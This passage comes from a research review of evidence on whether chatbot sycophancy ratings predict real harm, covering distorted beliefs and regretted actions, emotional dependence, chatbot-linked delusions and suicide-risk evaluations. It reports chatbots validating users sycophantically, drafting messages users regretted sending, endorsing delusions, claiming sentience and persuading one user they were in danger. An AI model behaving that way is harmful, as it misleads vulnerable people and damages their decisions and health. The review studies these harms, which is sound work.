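These ratings are accurate enough to estimate how common the patterns are, but not to count cases precisely. Claude's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. However, on a four-level scale, two people picking levels at random would be that close 62.5% of the time, and a "severe" rating counts as a match even if the human chose "moderate".

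The signs of distorted belief were remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and sometimes reports of later actions, such as ending a relationship, moving house or confronting a supposed conspirator. The signs of distorted action were mostly messages Claude had drafted to romantic interests or relatives, which users regretted sending. Some users reported that the recipient had blocked or rejected them.

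Most conversations with potential for harm contained no such signs. About 7,200 had moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and the rates in the table imply that roughly one in ten of these showed signs of a false belief. About 13,200 had that potential for actions, and the rates imply that only about one in fifty of these showed signs of a distorted action. These shares could understate or overstate the probability that such a conversation does harm. Sharma and colleagues think their counts are probably too low, because they examined each conversation alone and many people who regret a decision never go back to tell the chatbot. But some users may have already held the false belief, or might have ended the relationship anyway. Without a comparison group, the study can't show how many of these decisions Claude caused.

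An interaction with potential for harm can also cause none because harm was never likely. For example, a person who asks a chatbot for help wording a difficult message loses nothing by delegating it if the result expresses what they mean.

Sycophancy scores would catch only part of what the study found. Sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude could distort beliefs, partly because the rating scale counts sycophancy as a mild form of that distortion. Ratings for value judgements and actions depend mainly on how much the user lets Claude decide. Someone who asks Claude what to do at every step of a divorce could get frank, accurate answers and still end up with decisions that aren't their own. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is "necessary but not sufficient".

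The user's attitude toward Claude may be more informative. Signs of actual distortion were more common when users treated Claude as an authority or were strongly attached to it. But the same model rated the distortion and the user's attitude from the same conversation, so the two measures aren't independent.

### Why approval is a misleading outcome

If a developer compared its sycophancy scores with user satisfaction, which is easy to collect and available for every model, more sycophantic models would wrongly appear to be better for their users. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they also trusted the approving chatbot more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair".

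The thumbs-up ratings for Claude are harder to interpret. The above-average approval for conversations with potential for distortion comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. In the same sample, approval was below average when there were signs that users' value judgements or actions had actually been distorted. Sharma and colleagues point out that these signs often included expressions of regret, so they had partly selected conversations in which the user was already unhappy. The lower approval is therefore weak evidence that people recognise a bad decision once they have acted on it.

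Asking for ratings later wouldn't solve the problem, because bad decisions are too rare to affect an average much. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 people approve of a sycophantic chatbot, that 750 of 1,000 approve of a franker one, and that 20 users of the sycophantic chatbot later send a message they regret. If all 20 withdraw their approval, the sycophantic chatbot still has more approval, 780 to 750. Researchers would have to ask about the decision itself and count the people who regret it separately from those who liked the chat.

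Even that would miss people who came to believe something false. Most of them kept expressing the belief rather than regret, and their approval of the conversations stayed above average. The man who thinks his colleagues are threatening him through the office calendar might be just as grateful to the chatbot a month later, after losing his job.

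## Emotional dependence and withdrawal from other people

Eight rounds of chat can change someone's view of a quarrel, but researchers have to assign people to different chatbots for weeks and define dependence beforehand to test the third premise for emotional dependence.

### Telling dependence from heavy use

Emotional dependence involves attachment, while problematic use is use that a person struggles to control and that interferes with sleep, work or other parts of life. The two often overlap, but a programmer who can't stop asking a chatbot to check his code at three in the morning may feel no attachment to it.

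The number of hours someone spends with a chatbot isn't enough to tell whether they depend on it emotionally or are withdrawing from other people. A woman who practises Spanish with a chatbot for two hours a day may lose nothing by it, while a widower who writes to one for ten minutes each night may have stopped answering his daughter's calls because the chatbot is easier to talk to. In a survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. The factors they identified included problematic use, neuroticism and the size of a person's social network.

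Researchers usually measure loneliness, dependence and problematic use with questionnaires. On the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale, for example, people rate statements such as "I am no longer close to anyone" from 0 (never) to 3 (often), and researchers add up the ratings. Dependence questionnaires use a similar format for questions about a person's relationship with the chatbot.

These answers come from outside the transcript, but they rely on people noticing and admitting what has happened to them. The widower might sincerely answer that he just likes quiet evenings. A questionnaire about attachment also can't show what the attachment has displaced unless researchers separately ask how much time people spend with others. A change in the average score doesn't show how many people have become dependent.

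### Assigned voices and topics

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, assigned each person a way of talking to the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use.

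OpenAI says the trial was designed to show how features such as a model's personality affect users. The trial's comparison of the two voices comes closest to testing a personality rating.

Fang and colleagues detected no significant effect of either assignment on any of the four outcomes, although both the chatbot and the participants behaved differently across the groups.

That is evidence against large effects of voice style over four weeks, but smaller effects are harder to rule out. With about 327 people for each way of talking, a simple comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, though adjusting for people's starting scores would make it more sensitive. Participants used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. The researchers did not make the chatbot more sycophantic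 for any group, so the trial provides little evidence about sycophancy scores.

A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), reports that people who used voice had better emotional well-being once the analysis accounted for how long they used the chatbot. But if an engaging voice keeps people talking longer, and longer conversations make them lonelier, comparing only people who talked for the same amount of time leaves out that harm. Comparing the assigned groups without adjusting for time is better evidence of what happens to users when a company changes its chatbot's voice.

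### Why heavier users fare worse

In the same trial, people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. People who trusted the chatbot more and found it more socially attractive also tended to be more dependent and to report more problematic use. The companion paper found a similar pattern in data from ChatGPT, where very heavy users, such as the top tenth, showed more signs of emotional dependence.

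Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the pattern could arise even if the chatbot had no effect, because lonely people may talk to it more. Adjusting for loneliness at the start only partly solves this problem, because a questionnaire measures loneliness with error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that loneliness never changes during the trial, that it correlates with chatbot use at 0.3, and that the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8. After adjustment for the starting score, an extra standard deviation of use would still predict a final loneliness score about 0.06 standard deviations higher. In a trial of 981 people, that difference would usually be statistically significant.

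People's circumstances also change during a trial. Someone whose partner leaves in the second week may become lonelier and turn to the chatbot more, and researchers cannot account for that with a questionnaire from the first day.

Following people for longer helps to show whether chatbot use or loneliness changes first. 404 Media describes a study that surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. Higher chatbot use predicted greater loneliness later, and vice versa. The effects were small and similar in size. This suggests that at least part of the correlation comes from lonely people seeking out chatbots. The findings also fit the weak indirect associations in *Living with AI Companions*.

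How much people use a chatbot may therefore predict harm better than the style of its replies does, even if limiting their use would not make them less lonely.

### Three weeks of sycophantic advice

The longest of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* is the best test of whether sycophancy itself changes people's relationships. The researchers recruited 1,400 US adults and randomly assigned them to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations of at least seven turns each over three weeks. They chose from 16 topics, each involving something possibly unwise that the person had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The analysis included 1,364 participants.

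All three chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o. The sycophantic one was told to support the user's views. For the neutral one, a second step removed any validating language left in the reply. This is a better comparison than in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one.

The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral group, in standard deviations.

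| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the chatbot for advice, relative to friends and family | +0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | No |

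On the original seven-point scales, social satisfaction averaged 5.51 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. People's preference for asking friends and family rather than the chatbot was 0.37 points weaker in the sycophantic group, though they still slightly preferred friends and family.

In the trial, sycophancy made people less satisfied with their social lives, but there was no sign that they withdrew from other people. The effects were small. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a random member of the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The researchers had classed social satisfaction as an exploratory outcome in advance, so that result is more tentative than one for a primary outcome. The trial didn't measure dependence as defined here, and its topics gave sycophancy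 more opportunity to affect people than the questions they would ask in a typical week.

A small average effect could still matter for the people who are worst off. Suppose that 2% of a neutral chatbot's users score above a threshold for dependence, and that a sycophantic chatbot raises everyone's score by 0.2 standard deviations. About 3.2% would then score above it, or 12,000 more people for every million users. It is unknown whether dependence scores would shift this way.

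The researchers suggest that people became less satisfied because the chatbot made them feel almost as understood as the people in their lives did. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group, the difference was only 0.13. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. But the researchers assigned the chatbots and did not control how understood people felt, so something else could have affected both the gap and their satisfaction.

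The researchers tested one other explanation, that talking to the chatbot made people blame whoever they had discussed. In a separate study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not increase blame compared with a conversation with the neutral one.

Users also felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. This could be an early sign of attachment, which a product with memory might strengthen. Three weeks is too short to tell whether the feeling levels off.

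The claim about "effort" in the paper's title rests on another of the five studies, in which 592 people each had one conversation with a chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected that being understood by a friend, partner or relative would take more effort, by 0.18 standard deviations. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough, by 0.26 standard deviations. The researchers asked what people expected of the next conversation but did not check whether it took place or how it went.

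### Companion chatbots and word games

A trial comparing a companion chatbot with an unrelated activity might show whether such chatbots pull people away from others. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants uploaded screenshots to prove that they had done the task each day, and 155 of them finished the trial.

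The Replika group and the games group did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a questionnaire measure that covers belonging and satisfaction with social life. On days 7 and 14, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support, about 1.9 on a five-point scale compared with about 1.5 in the games group. By day 21 there was no significant difference. The stronger wish could mean that the chatbot left people wanting more company, or that it encouraged them to seek out others.

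This result is reassuring only about large effects. With groups of 78 and 77 people, the trial had roughly a one in four chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the size of the sycophantic chatbot's effect on social satisfaction.

People's own accounts of Replika's effects didn't match their questionnaire scores. Participants who saw it as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships, with a correlation of 0.71 by the last day, but seeing it as humanlike had no significant correlation with their social health scores. Participants may have noticed real benefits that the social health scale missed, or people who like a chatbot may give it credit for improvements that didn't happen.

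A supportive style may also help less than people hope. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial in which 296 first-semester students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

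### Whether prior loneliness or a benchmark score predicts the effect

The evidence that lonely people fare worse with any chatbot is stronger than the evidence that they are especially sensitive to a sycophantic one. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being*, people who were lonelier at the start of the trial tended to have worse outcomes at the end. In the three-week sycophancy trial, the effects on the primary outcomes did not differ significantly between people with strong and weak social networks. Among the Replika users, a wish for company predicted seeing the chatbot as humanlike, with a correlation of 0.40, but loneliness on the first day did not.

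None of these trials shows that a better benchmark score means less dependence. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* comes closest, because its researchers checked their chatbots before the trial with a procedure for which they cite ELEPHANT. They used this check, an automated judge and participants' own ratings to confirm that the chatbots behaved as intended. They then compared the groups but did not test whether the scores predicted outcomes. Three versions of one model were also too few to estimate that relationship.

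Guingrich and Graziano measured how humanlike Replika seemed to each user, which depends partly on the user. To connect their results to a chatbot's personality rating, they would have needed to study at least two companion chatbots with different ratings.

### What psychologists see in their patients

Trials that follow volunteers for a few weeks may miss the people who are worst affected, some of whom see a psychologist. In an April 2026 survey by the American Psychological Association, 36% of psychologists reported dependency on chatbots among their patients, and 15% reported distorted thinking or delusions.

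It would be a mistake to conclude that 36% of patients are dependent on chatbots. A psychologist with one dependent patient and forty-nine others could truthfully report having seen the problem. If each psychologist sees n patients, and each patient independently has a probability p of being dependent, then

share of psychologists with at least one dependent patient = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If psychologists see 50 patients each, only about 0.9% of patients need to be dependent on chatbots for 36% of psychologists to have at least one such patient. If they see 20 each, the figure is 2.2%. For 15% of psychologists to have a patient with distorted thinking or delusions, about 0.3% of patients need to be affected if each psychologist sees 50. The true shares of patients could be higher if these patients are concentrated in a few practices, or if psychologists miss cases because they don't ask about chatbots.

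The share of psychologists' patients who depend on a chatbot or withdraw from other people wouldn't apply to chatbot users in general, because people who see a psychologist are more likely to be in distress. Some of these patients would also have become isolated without a chatbot. To connect psychologists' reports to a sycophancy score, psychologists would have to record which chatbot each patient used, for how long, and how the patient was doing before using it.

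## Reinforced delusions and psychosis

Researchers have run trials on how chatbots affect quarrels and loneliness, but they can't do the same for delusions, because they would have to give people a chatbot that they expect to make some of them psychotic. The evidence comes instead from the chat logs and medical records of people who had already become unwell, and from doctors' reports of individual cases.

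### Four roles in a delusion

"AI psychosis" is a media label, not a diagnosis, and people use it for quite different cases. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, and two co-authors sort these cases by which of four roles the chatbot plays in the delusion. Torous explains the roles in Harvard University's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*. The table applies them to the man who believes that his colleagues are threatening him through the office calendar.

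| Role | What happens | The man with the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | The chatbot triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness | He was well and only asked why his meetings kept moving, and the chatbot suggested a hidden message |
| Amplifier | The chatbot worsens symptoms in someone with a history of psychosis or delusions | He had been ill before and suspected a threat, and the chatbot's agreement made him certain |
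| Co-author | The chatbot and the user develop a story over time that encourages risky action | Over several weeks, they work out who is behind the threats and how he should confront them |
| Object | The chatbot becomes the focus of the delusion | He decides that the chatbot is alive and that his colleagues want to silence it |

A sycophancy score is most likely to predict amplification, because it measures how readily a chatbot agrees with what a user already believes, and a chatbot amplifies a delusion by agreeing with it.

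A chatbot's sycophancy could partly predict whether it helps develop a user's delusion. Agreement keeps a shared story going, but the chatbot also has to add to the story, which it could do without flattering the user. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who seem to drift towards delusions over days or weeks, so a score for single replies could also miss the problem.

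The link to the catalyst role is weaker, because the user has no delusion at the start for the chatbot to agree with. The link is weakest for the object role. Torous points out that people have long had delusions about radios and televisions, which can't agree with anyone. A chatbot that claims to have feelings may encourage the belief that it is alive, but researchers would have to rate those claims separately from sycophancy.

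In practice, doctors find it hard to tell the roles apart. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a chatbot may have been a catalyst. The patient was a 26-year-old medical professional whose brother had died three years earlier. According to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, she had just worked a 36-hour shift when she began asking GPT-4o whether he had left a digital trace. During a later sleepless night, the chatbot first replied that it could not replace him, but then told her about "digital resurrection tools" and assured her that she wasn't crazy. She was soon in a psychiatric hospital, believing she could communicate with her brother through the chatbot.

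Joseph Pierre, who led the case report, says she had no such idea before that night. But she was also grieving, short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants. A psychiatrist and a neuropsychiatrist who were not involved in her care are cautious about the chatbot's role. One considers it unlikely to have been the only cause, and the other says it can be hard to tell whether a chatbot triggered an episode or amplified one that was already beginning.

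### Nineteen users' chat logs

The largest study of real conversations of this kind is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026). The Stanford-led team analysed 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically.

Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers used a survey to ask volunteers for their chat logs. They found these volunteers through public announcements, personal referrals, journalists and the Human Line Project, a non-profit organisation for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. The researchers left out logs that weren't in English, that they couldn't process, or that showed no evidence of delusions.

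They then read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things users or chatbots did, such as claiming that the chatbot was conscious. Google's Gemini 3 Flash read every message, along with the three before it, and scored how well the message matched each code. To check the model, three people judged each of 560 message-and-code pairs. The model's agreement with the majority was moderate, with a kappa of 0.57.

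The table shows rates averaged across participants, so the one participant whose logs contain 31% of all the messages doesn't dominate them. The last column shows how many of the model's positive labels the human majority confirmed in the check.

| Behaviour | Average share of messages | Labels confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65% of the chatbot's | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or the chat | 37.5% of the chatbot's | 4 of 13 |
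| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% of the chatbot's | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of the chatbot's | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of the chatbot's | 13 of 14 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% of the user's | 8 of 12 |

Moore and colleagues say in one place that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained some marker of sycophancy, and in another that more than 80% did. They also found signs of delusion in more than 45% of all messages, including those in which the chatbot exaggerated its abilities or talked about awakening and consciousness.

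These rates are probably too high. In the half of the check that used randomly chosen messages, the model labelled 49 cases as showing the behaviour, while the human majority labelled only 25. The sycophancy category is also broader than this report's definition of sycophancy. For example, a therapist's reply that restates a patient's words before disagreeing could match one of the codes.

Even so, the logs show that chatbots endorse delusions in real use as well as in simulations. Journalists had investigated some of the cases and corroborated the events in the logs. One user gave the chatbot articles and accounts from acquaintances that contradicted its claims about its own sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for discovering something others wanted to suppress. Another user began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe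 it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

### Why the logs need comparison users

All 19 people in the study reported harm, and the researchers excluded anyone whose logs showed no delusions. Since the outcome is the same for everyone, no score can correlate with it.

An invented example shows what is missing. Suppose that 80% of harmed users had a highly sycophantic chatbot. Whether that is a warning sign depends on how many similar users had one and came to no harm. The usual way to compare the two groups is the odds ratio,

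odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)],

where p₁ is the share of harmed users with a sycophantic chatbot and p₀ is the share of unharmed users with one. If p₀ is 40%, the odds ratio is 6, and sycophancy is strongly associated with harm. If p₀ is also 80%, the odds ratio is 1 and sycophancy predicts nothing. If p₀ is 95%, it is about 0.2, and users of sycophantic chatbots are less likely to come to harm. Logs from harmed users can only supply p₁.

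The ELEPHANT test gives some reason to think that p₀ would be high. In it, eleven models validated the user in 72% of their replies to ordinary requests for advice. The two studies define validation differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but chatbots clearly also affirm users often in conversations that don't end badly.

The comparison users would also have to resemble the harmed ones in how much they wrote, when, and about what, because chatbots mirror what users write. Moore and colleagues found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. A person who writes about having discovered a new branch of mathematics may likewise get grander replies than someone who asks for help with homework, so a high sycophancy score could be a result of the delusion.

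Timing within a conversation doesn't establish cause. Messages in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest were followed by conversations more than twice as long, but the researchers point out that such messages could either prolong a conversation or result from a user already being deeply involved. The sycophancy ratings also aren't independent of the outcome, because the same model labelled both sycophancy and delusions in the same logs. The study had no diagnoses or other clinical outcomes to check these labels against.

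GPT-4o wrote 81% of the messages for which Moore and colleagues could identify the model. They also found sycophancy and delusional content in conversations with GPT-5, but had too little data to compare the two models.

### Searching medical records

Medical records come closer to an independent outcome because clinicians write them for other purposes. In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the clinical notes of 53,974 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025.

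They searched more than ten million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten alternative spellings of each, which they got from ChatGPT. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes independently and judged whether chatbot use had potentially contributed to each patient's symptoms, then discussed the cases on which they differed. They found potentially harmful consequences of chatbot use in 38 patients. Delusions were the most common, in 11 patients, followed by suicidality or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five.

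The researchers' definition of harm included cases in which a chatbot was merely the object of a delusion, so some of the 11 patients might have had a similar delusion about a television instead. The notes also included 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that looked constructive, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States published a larger search in *JAMA Psychiatry* on 7 October 2026. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that it covered 215,712 patients who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers searched the records for words related to AI and kept patients who had a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder. That left 73 people, whom they sorted into three groups,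 as Лищук (2026), in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, explains:

- 28 had "AI psychosis", meaning that use of a chatbot had worsened their symptoms
- 17 had used a chatbot for something neutral, such as finding recipes
- 28 had delusions that involved AI, but no documented use of a chatbot

Seventeen of the 28 patients with AI psychosis (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the neutral users and 29% of those with delusions about AI. Both differences were statistically significant. The patients with AI psychosis did not differ significantly from the others in past psychiatric admissions, prescriptions or suicide attempts.

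Sheffield thinks people in the early stages of psychosis are especially vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. This is plausible and fits amplification well. But the patients with AI psychosis were also younger than the others, and psychosis usually begins in early adulthood, so their group would contain more first episodes even if chatbots had no effect. Doctors may also take a fuller history, including questions about chatbots, when someone first becomes psychotic.

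The Vanderbilt researchers assigned the chatbot one of the four roles in each of the 28 cases of AI psychosis. They classed it as an amplifier in 18 cases, an object in six, a catalyst in three and a co-author in one. Since 17 patients were in a first episode and only 10 cases fell outside the amplifier role, at least seven amplifier cases must have been first episodes. Torous's definition of an amplifier requires a documented history of psychosis or delusions, which someone in a first episode is unlikely to have, but the Vanderbilt team counted any worsening of existing symptoms. Under Torous's definition, some of these first-episode cases might have counted as catalysts or fitted none of the roles. The researchers had no clinically validated scale for making these judgements.

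The Danish rate looks much higher than the Vanderbilt rate until one compares only delusions.

| | Central Denmark Region | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Patients covered | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| Cases | 38 with any potential harm, 11 of them with delusions | 28 with AI psychosis |
| Cases per 10,000 patients | 7.0 for any harm, 2.0 for delusions | 1.3 |

Neither rate is a good estimate of how many patients chatbots affect. The Danish services didn't routinely ask patients about chatbots, so a case appears only if the subject came up and someone wrote it down. The Danish search terms would also have missed a note that mentioned only "Gemini", "Replika" or "an AI". *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, notes that some people tell their clinician that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it. Their clinician then has no good way of judging whether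 the chatbot amplified a delusion or the patient was merely using it while the delusion developed.

### Why case counts can't rank chatbots

ChatGPT appeared in 15 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases of AI psychosis (53.6%). Лищук says these patients used it, while Коммерсантъ's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026) says only that it was mentioned. Either way, the figure doesn't by itself show that ChatGPT is the most dangerous chatbot.

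Comparing risks requires dividing each product's cases by its number of users. Suppose that 10,000 Vanderbilt patients used a chatbot, that each used only one, and that the 13 cases in which ChatGPT did not appear all involved other products. The table shows the risk for three hypothetical splits of these patients between ChatGPT and other products.

| ChatGPT users | Users of other chatbots | ChatGPT cases per 10,000 users | Other cases per 10,000 users |
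|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 3,000 | 21 | 43 |
| 5,360 | 4,640 | 28 | 28 |
| 3,000 | 7,000 | 50 | 19 |

If ChatGPT had 70% of the users, its risk per user would be half that of the other chatbots. If it had 30%, its risk would be more than two and a half times theirs. The 15 cases are the same in every row. Nobody seems to know which row is closest to the truth because, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, there are hardly any estimates of how many psychiatric patients use chatbots for their mental health, let alone which chatbots they use.

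Twenty-four of the 28 cases (85.7%) came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the Vanderbilt researchers connect this with the model's well-known sycophancy. About 57% of the study period fell after the release, so a constant rate would have produced 16 cases in that time. But the monthly rate was about 4.5 times as high after the release as before it.

GPT-4o could have caused a rise of that size, but so could growth in chatbot use. The study period began the day after ChatGPT's public launch, when hardly any patients could have been using it. If, on average, 4.5 times as many patients used chatbots in the later period, the risk per user did not change. Doctors also became more likely to ask about chatbots as news reports spread, which would raise the count even if neither use nor risk had changed.

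Cases after GPT-4o's release didn't necessarily involve GPT-4o. ChatGPT appeared in only 15 cases, so at least nine of the 24 later cases have no recorded link to it. Others may have involved GPT-5, which OpenAI released well before the study ended.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how many patients used each model each month and how often clinicians asked about chatbot use. The evidence that GPT-4o contributed to these cases would be much stronger if cases per user jumped among people who switched to it but not among users of other chatbots over the same months.

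### Comparing the cases with SIM-VAIL's ranking

SIM-VAIL, the audit with simulated vulnerable users, ranked Claude Sonnet 4.5 safest of nine models, GPT-5 second, and Grok 4 last. Yet in the hospital cases, ChatGPT, the product that runs GPT-5, was the chatbot most often linked to psychosis. The two rankings can differ because SIM-VAIL estimates how badly a model behaves with a given kind of user, while the case count also depends on how many such users each product has.

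A dangerous chatbot with few users could easily be missing from the records. Suppose that ChatGPT has 50 times as many users as Grok among a hospital's patients, and that Grok carries three times the risk per user. If the hospital recorded 15 ChatGPT cases, we would expect 15 × 3 / 50 = 0.9 Grok cases, with a 41% chance of seeing none. Grok's absence would therefore be almost no evidence of whether SIM-VAIL had ranked it correctly.

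The records would also need to name the model, because "ChatGPT" in a patient's notes could mean GPT-4o, GPT-5 or something else. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* summarises a study in which clinicians rated replies from three versions of ChatGPT to messages with psychotic content, without knowing which version had written them. All three often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies, and their confidence intervals overlapped, but GPT-5 did better than the free version that most people use. A hospital that records only the product's name can't test whether versions with worse ratings lead to more illness.

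The cases and SIM-VAIL point to the same kinds of users as vulnerable. SIM-VAIL's simulated users with psychosis or mania got some of the worst replies, and delusions were the most common harm in the Danish records. This mildly supports using such tests to find dangerous combinations of user and reply, but it doesn't validate their ranking of the models.

### Too few cases or too many

Østergaard believes that the recorded cases are "the tip of the iceberg" and that many others are never recorded. In Aarhus University's *New research*, he argues that chatbots tend to validate what users believe, an obvious problem for someone with a delusion. He attributes part of the rise in recorded cases to greater awareness among staff, and accepts that his study doesn't prove causation. But he thinks the evidence is strong enough to advise people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be careful with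 chatbots.

The survey of psychologists somewhat supports his view. If each psychologist sees 50 patients, their answers imply that about 0.3% of patients have distorted thinking or delusions linked to chatbots, more than 20 times the Vanderbilt share. But the survey covered a broader range of problems and different patients, and these differences, rather than under-recording, may explain much of the gap.

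Torous expected a wave of patients after reading about AI psychosis in the news, but says it never came. He warns that news reports often lack a person's medical and family history, and that people now apply the label whenever AI is involved. Someone developing schizophrenia may form a delusion about a chatbot, but would probably develop the illness without using one. Heavy use can also lead to sleepless nights and isolation, which can trigger psychosis in a predisposed person however the chatbot replies. In the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors regarded the chatbot as one of several interacting factors rather than the main cause.

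Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London who reviewed 20 media reports, prefers the term "AI-associated delusions" to psychosis, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*. He prefers it because researchers have found no evidence connecting chatbots with other psychotic symptoms, such as hallucinations or disorganised thinking. Moore and colleagues also speak of delusions. The choice of term affects which cases a study would count. The Vanderbilt search required a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder, so it would have missed an undiagnosed person who lost a job over an imaginary discovery in physics.

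Østergaard and Torous disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they are mostly talking about different quantities. Suppose that a hospital records R cases, that these are a share c of all such cases among its patients, and that a chatbot really made the illness worse in a share a of them. If a is the same for unrecorded cases, then

patients made worse = R × a / c.

Østergaard argues that c is small, and Torous cautions that a may be small too. For the 28 Vanderbilt cases, c = 10% and a = 50% would mean that chatbots had made 140 patients worse, while c = 50% and a = 10% would mean about six. Clinicians could raise c by asking every patient about chatbots. Estimating a is harder because it depends on what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot.

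The values of a and c probably differ between chatbots, so they may affect the ranking as well as the total. Doctors who have read about GPT-4o may be more likely to ask about ChatGPT than about other products, which would raise c for ChatGPT and make it look worse by comparison. People who are becoming ill may seek out the chatbot that agrees with them most, which would raise that chatbot's case count but lower its value of a.

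## Suicidal crises

Suicide is hard to use for testing whether a chatbot's ratings predict harm, even though a death is easier to verify than a delusion. Suicide is so rare that a study would have to follow an enormous number of users, and families often don't know what a relative wrote to a chatbot. Researchers have instead rated how chatbots reply to people who mention suicide, most of whom were simulated.

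### Thoughts, plans, attempts and deaths

Suicidal thoughts range from wishing not to wake up to considering how to die. A plan is more specific, and an attempt is an act of self-injury with some intention of dying. Most people who think about suicide never attempt it, and some attempts follow almost no planning, so researchers can't use a count of thoughts, plans or attempts as a proxy for either of the others. Self-harm without any wish to die is separate from all three. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) gave it its own category in *Between Help and Harm*, where they rated five models' replies to 2,046 messages from people in distress. They "do not claim predictive validity" for their categories, which describe what a message expresses, not what its writer will do.

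Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she sometimes wishes she wouldn't wake up. The chatbot asks whether she is thinking of killing herself, gives her a helpline number and encourages her to ring her sister. Clinicians would probably rate the reply highly, but the rating would be the same whether she rang her sister that evening or ended the chat and made a suicide plan a week later. The reply could also affect one stage of a suicidal crisis and not another. If her sister comes to stay, the woman may be less likely to attempt suicide even though she thinks about it as often as before.

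### Ninety simulated conversations

VERA-MH is an automated test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* checks the test's ratings against those of clinicians. The researchers wrote ten user profiles with different levels of risk and openness and had three language models play each one. They paired each of these 30 simulated users with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which produced 90 conversations of up to 20 turns.

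Three clinicians from a pool of six rated each conversation on five dimensions: whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and respected the limits of what an AI should do. Each of the 1,350 ratings was "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant".

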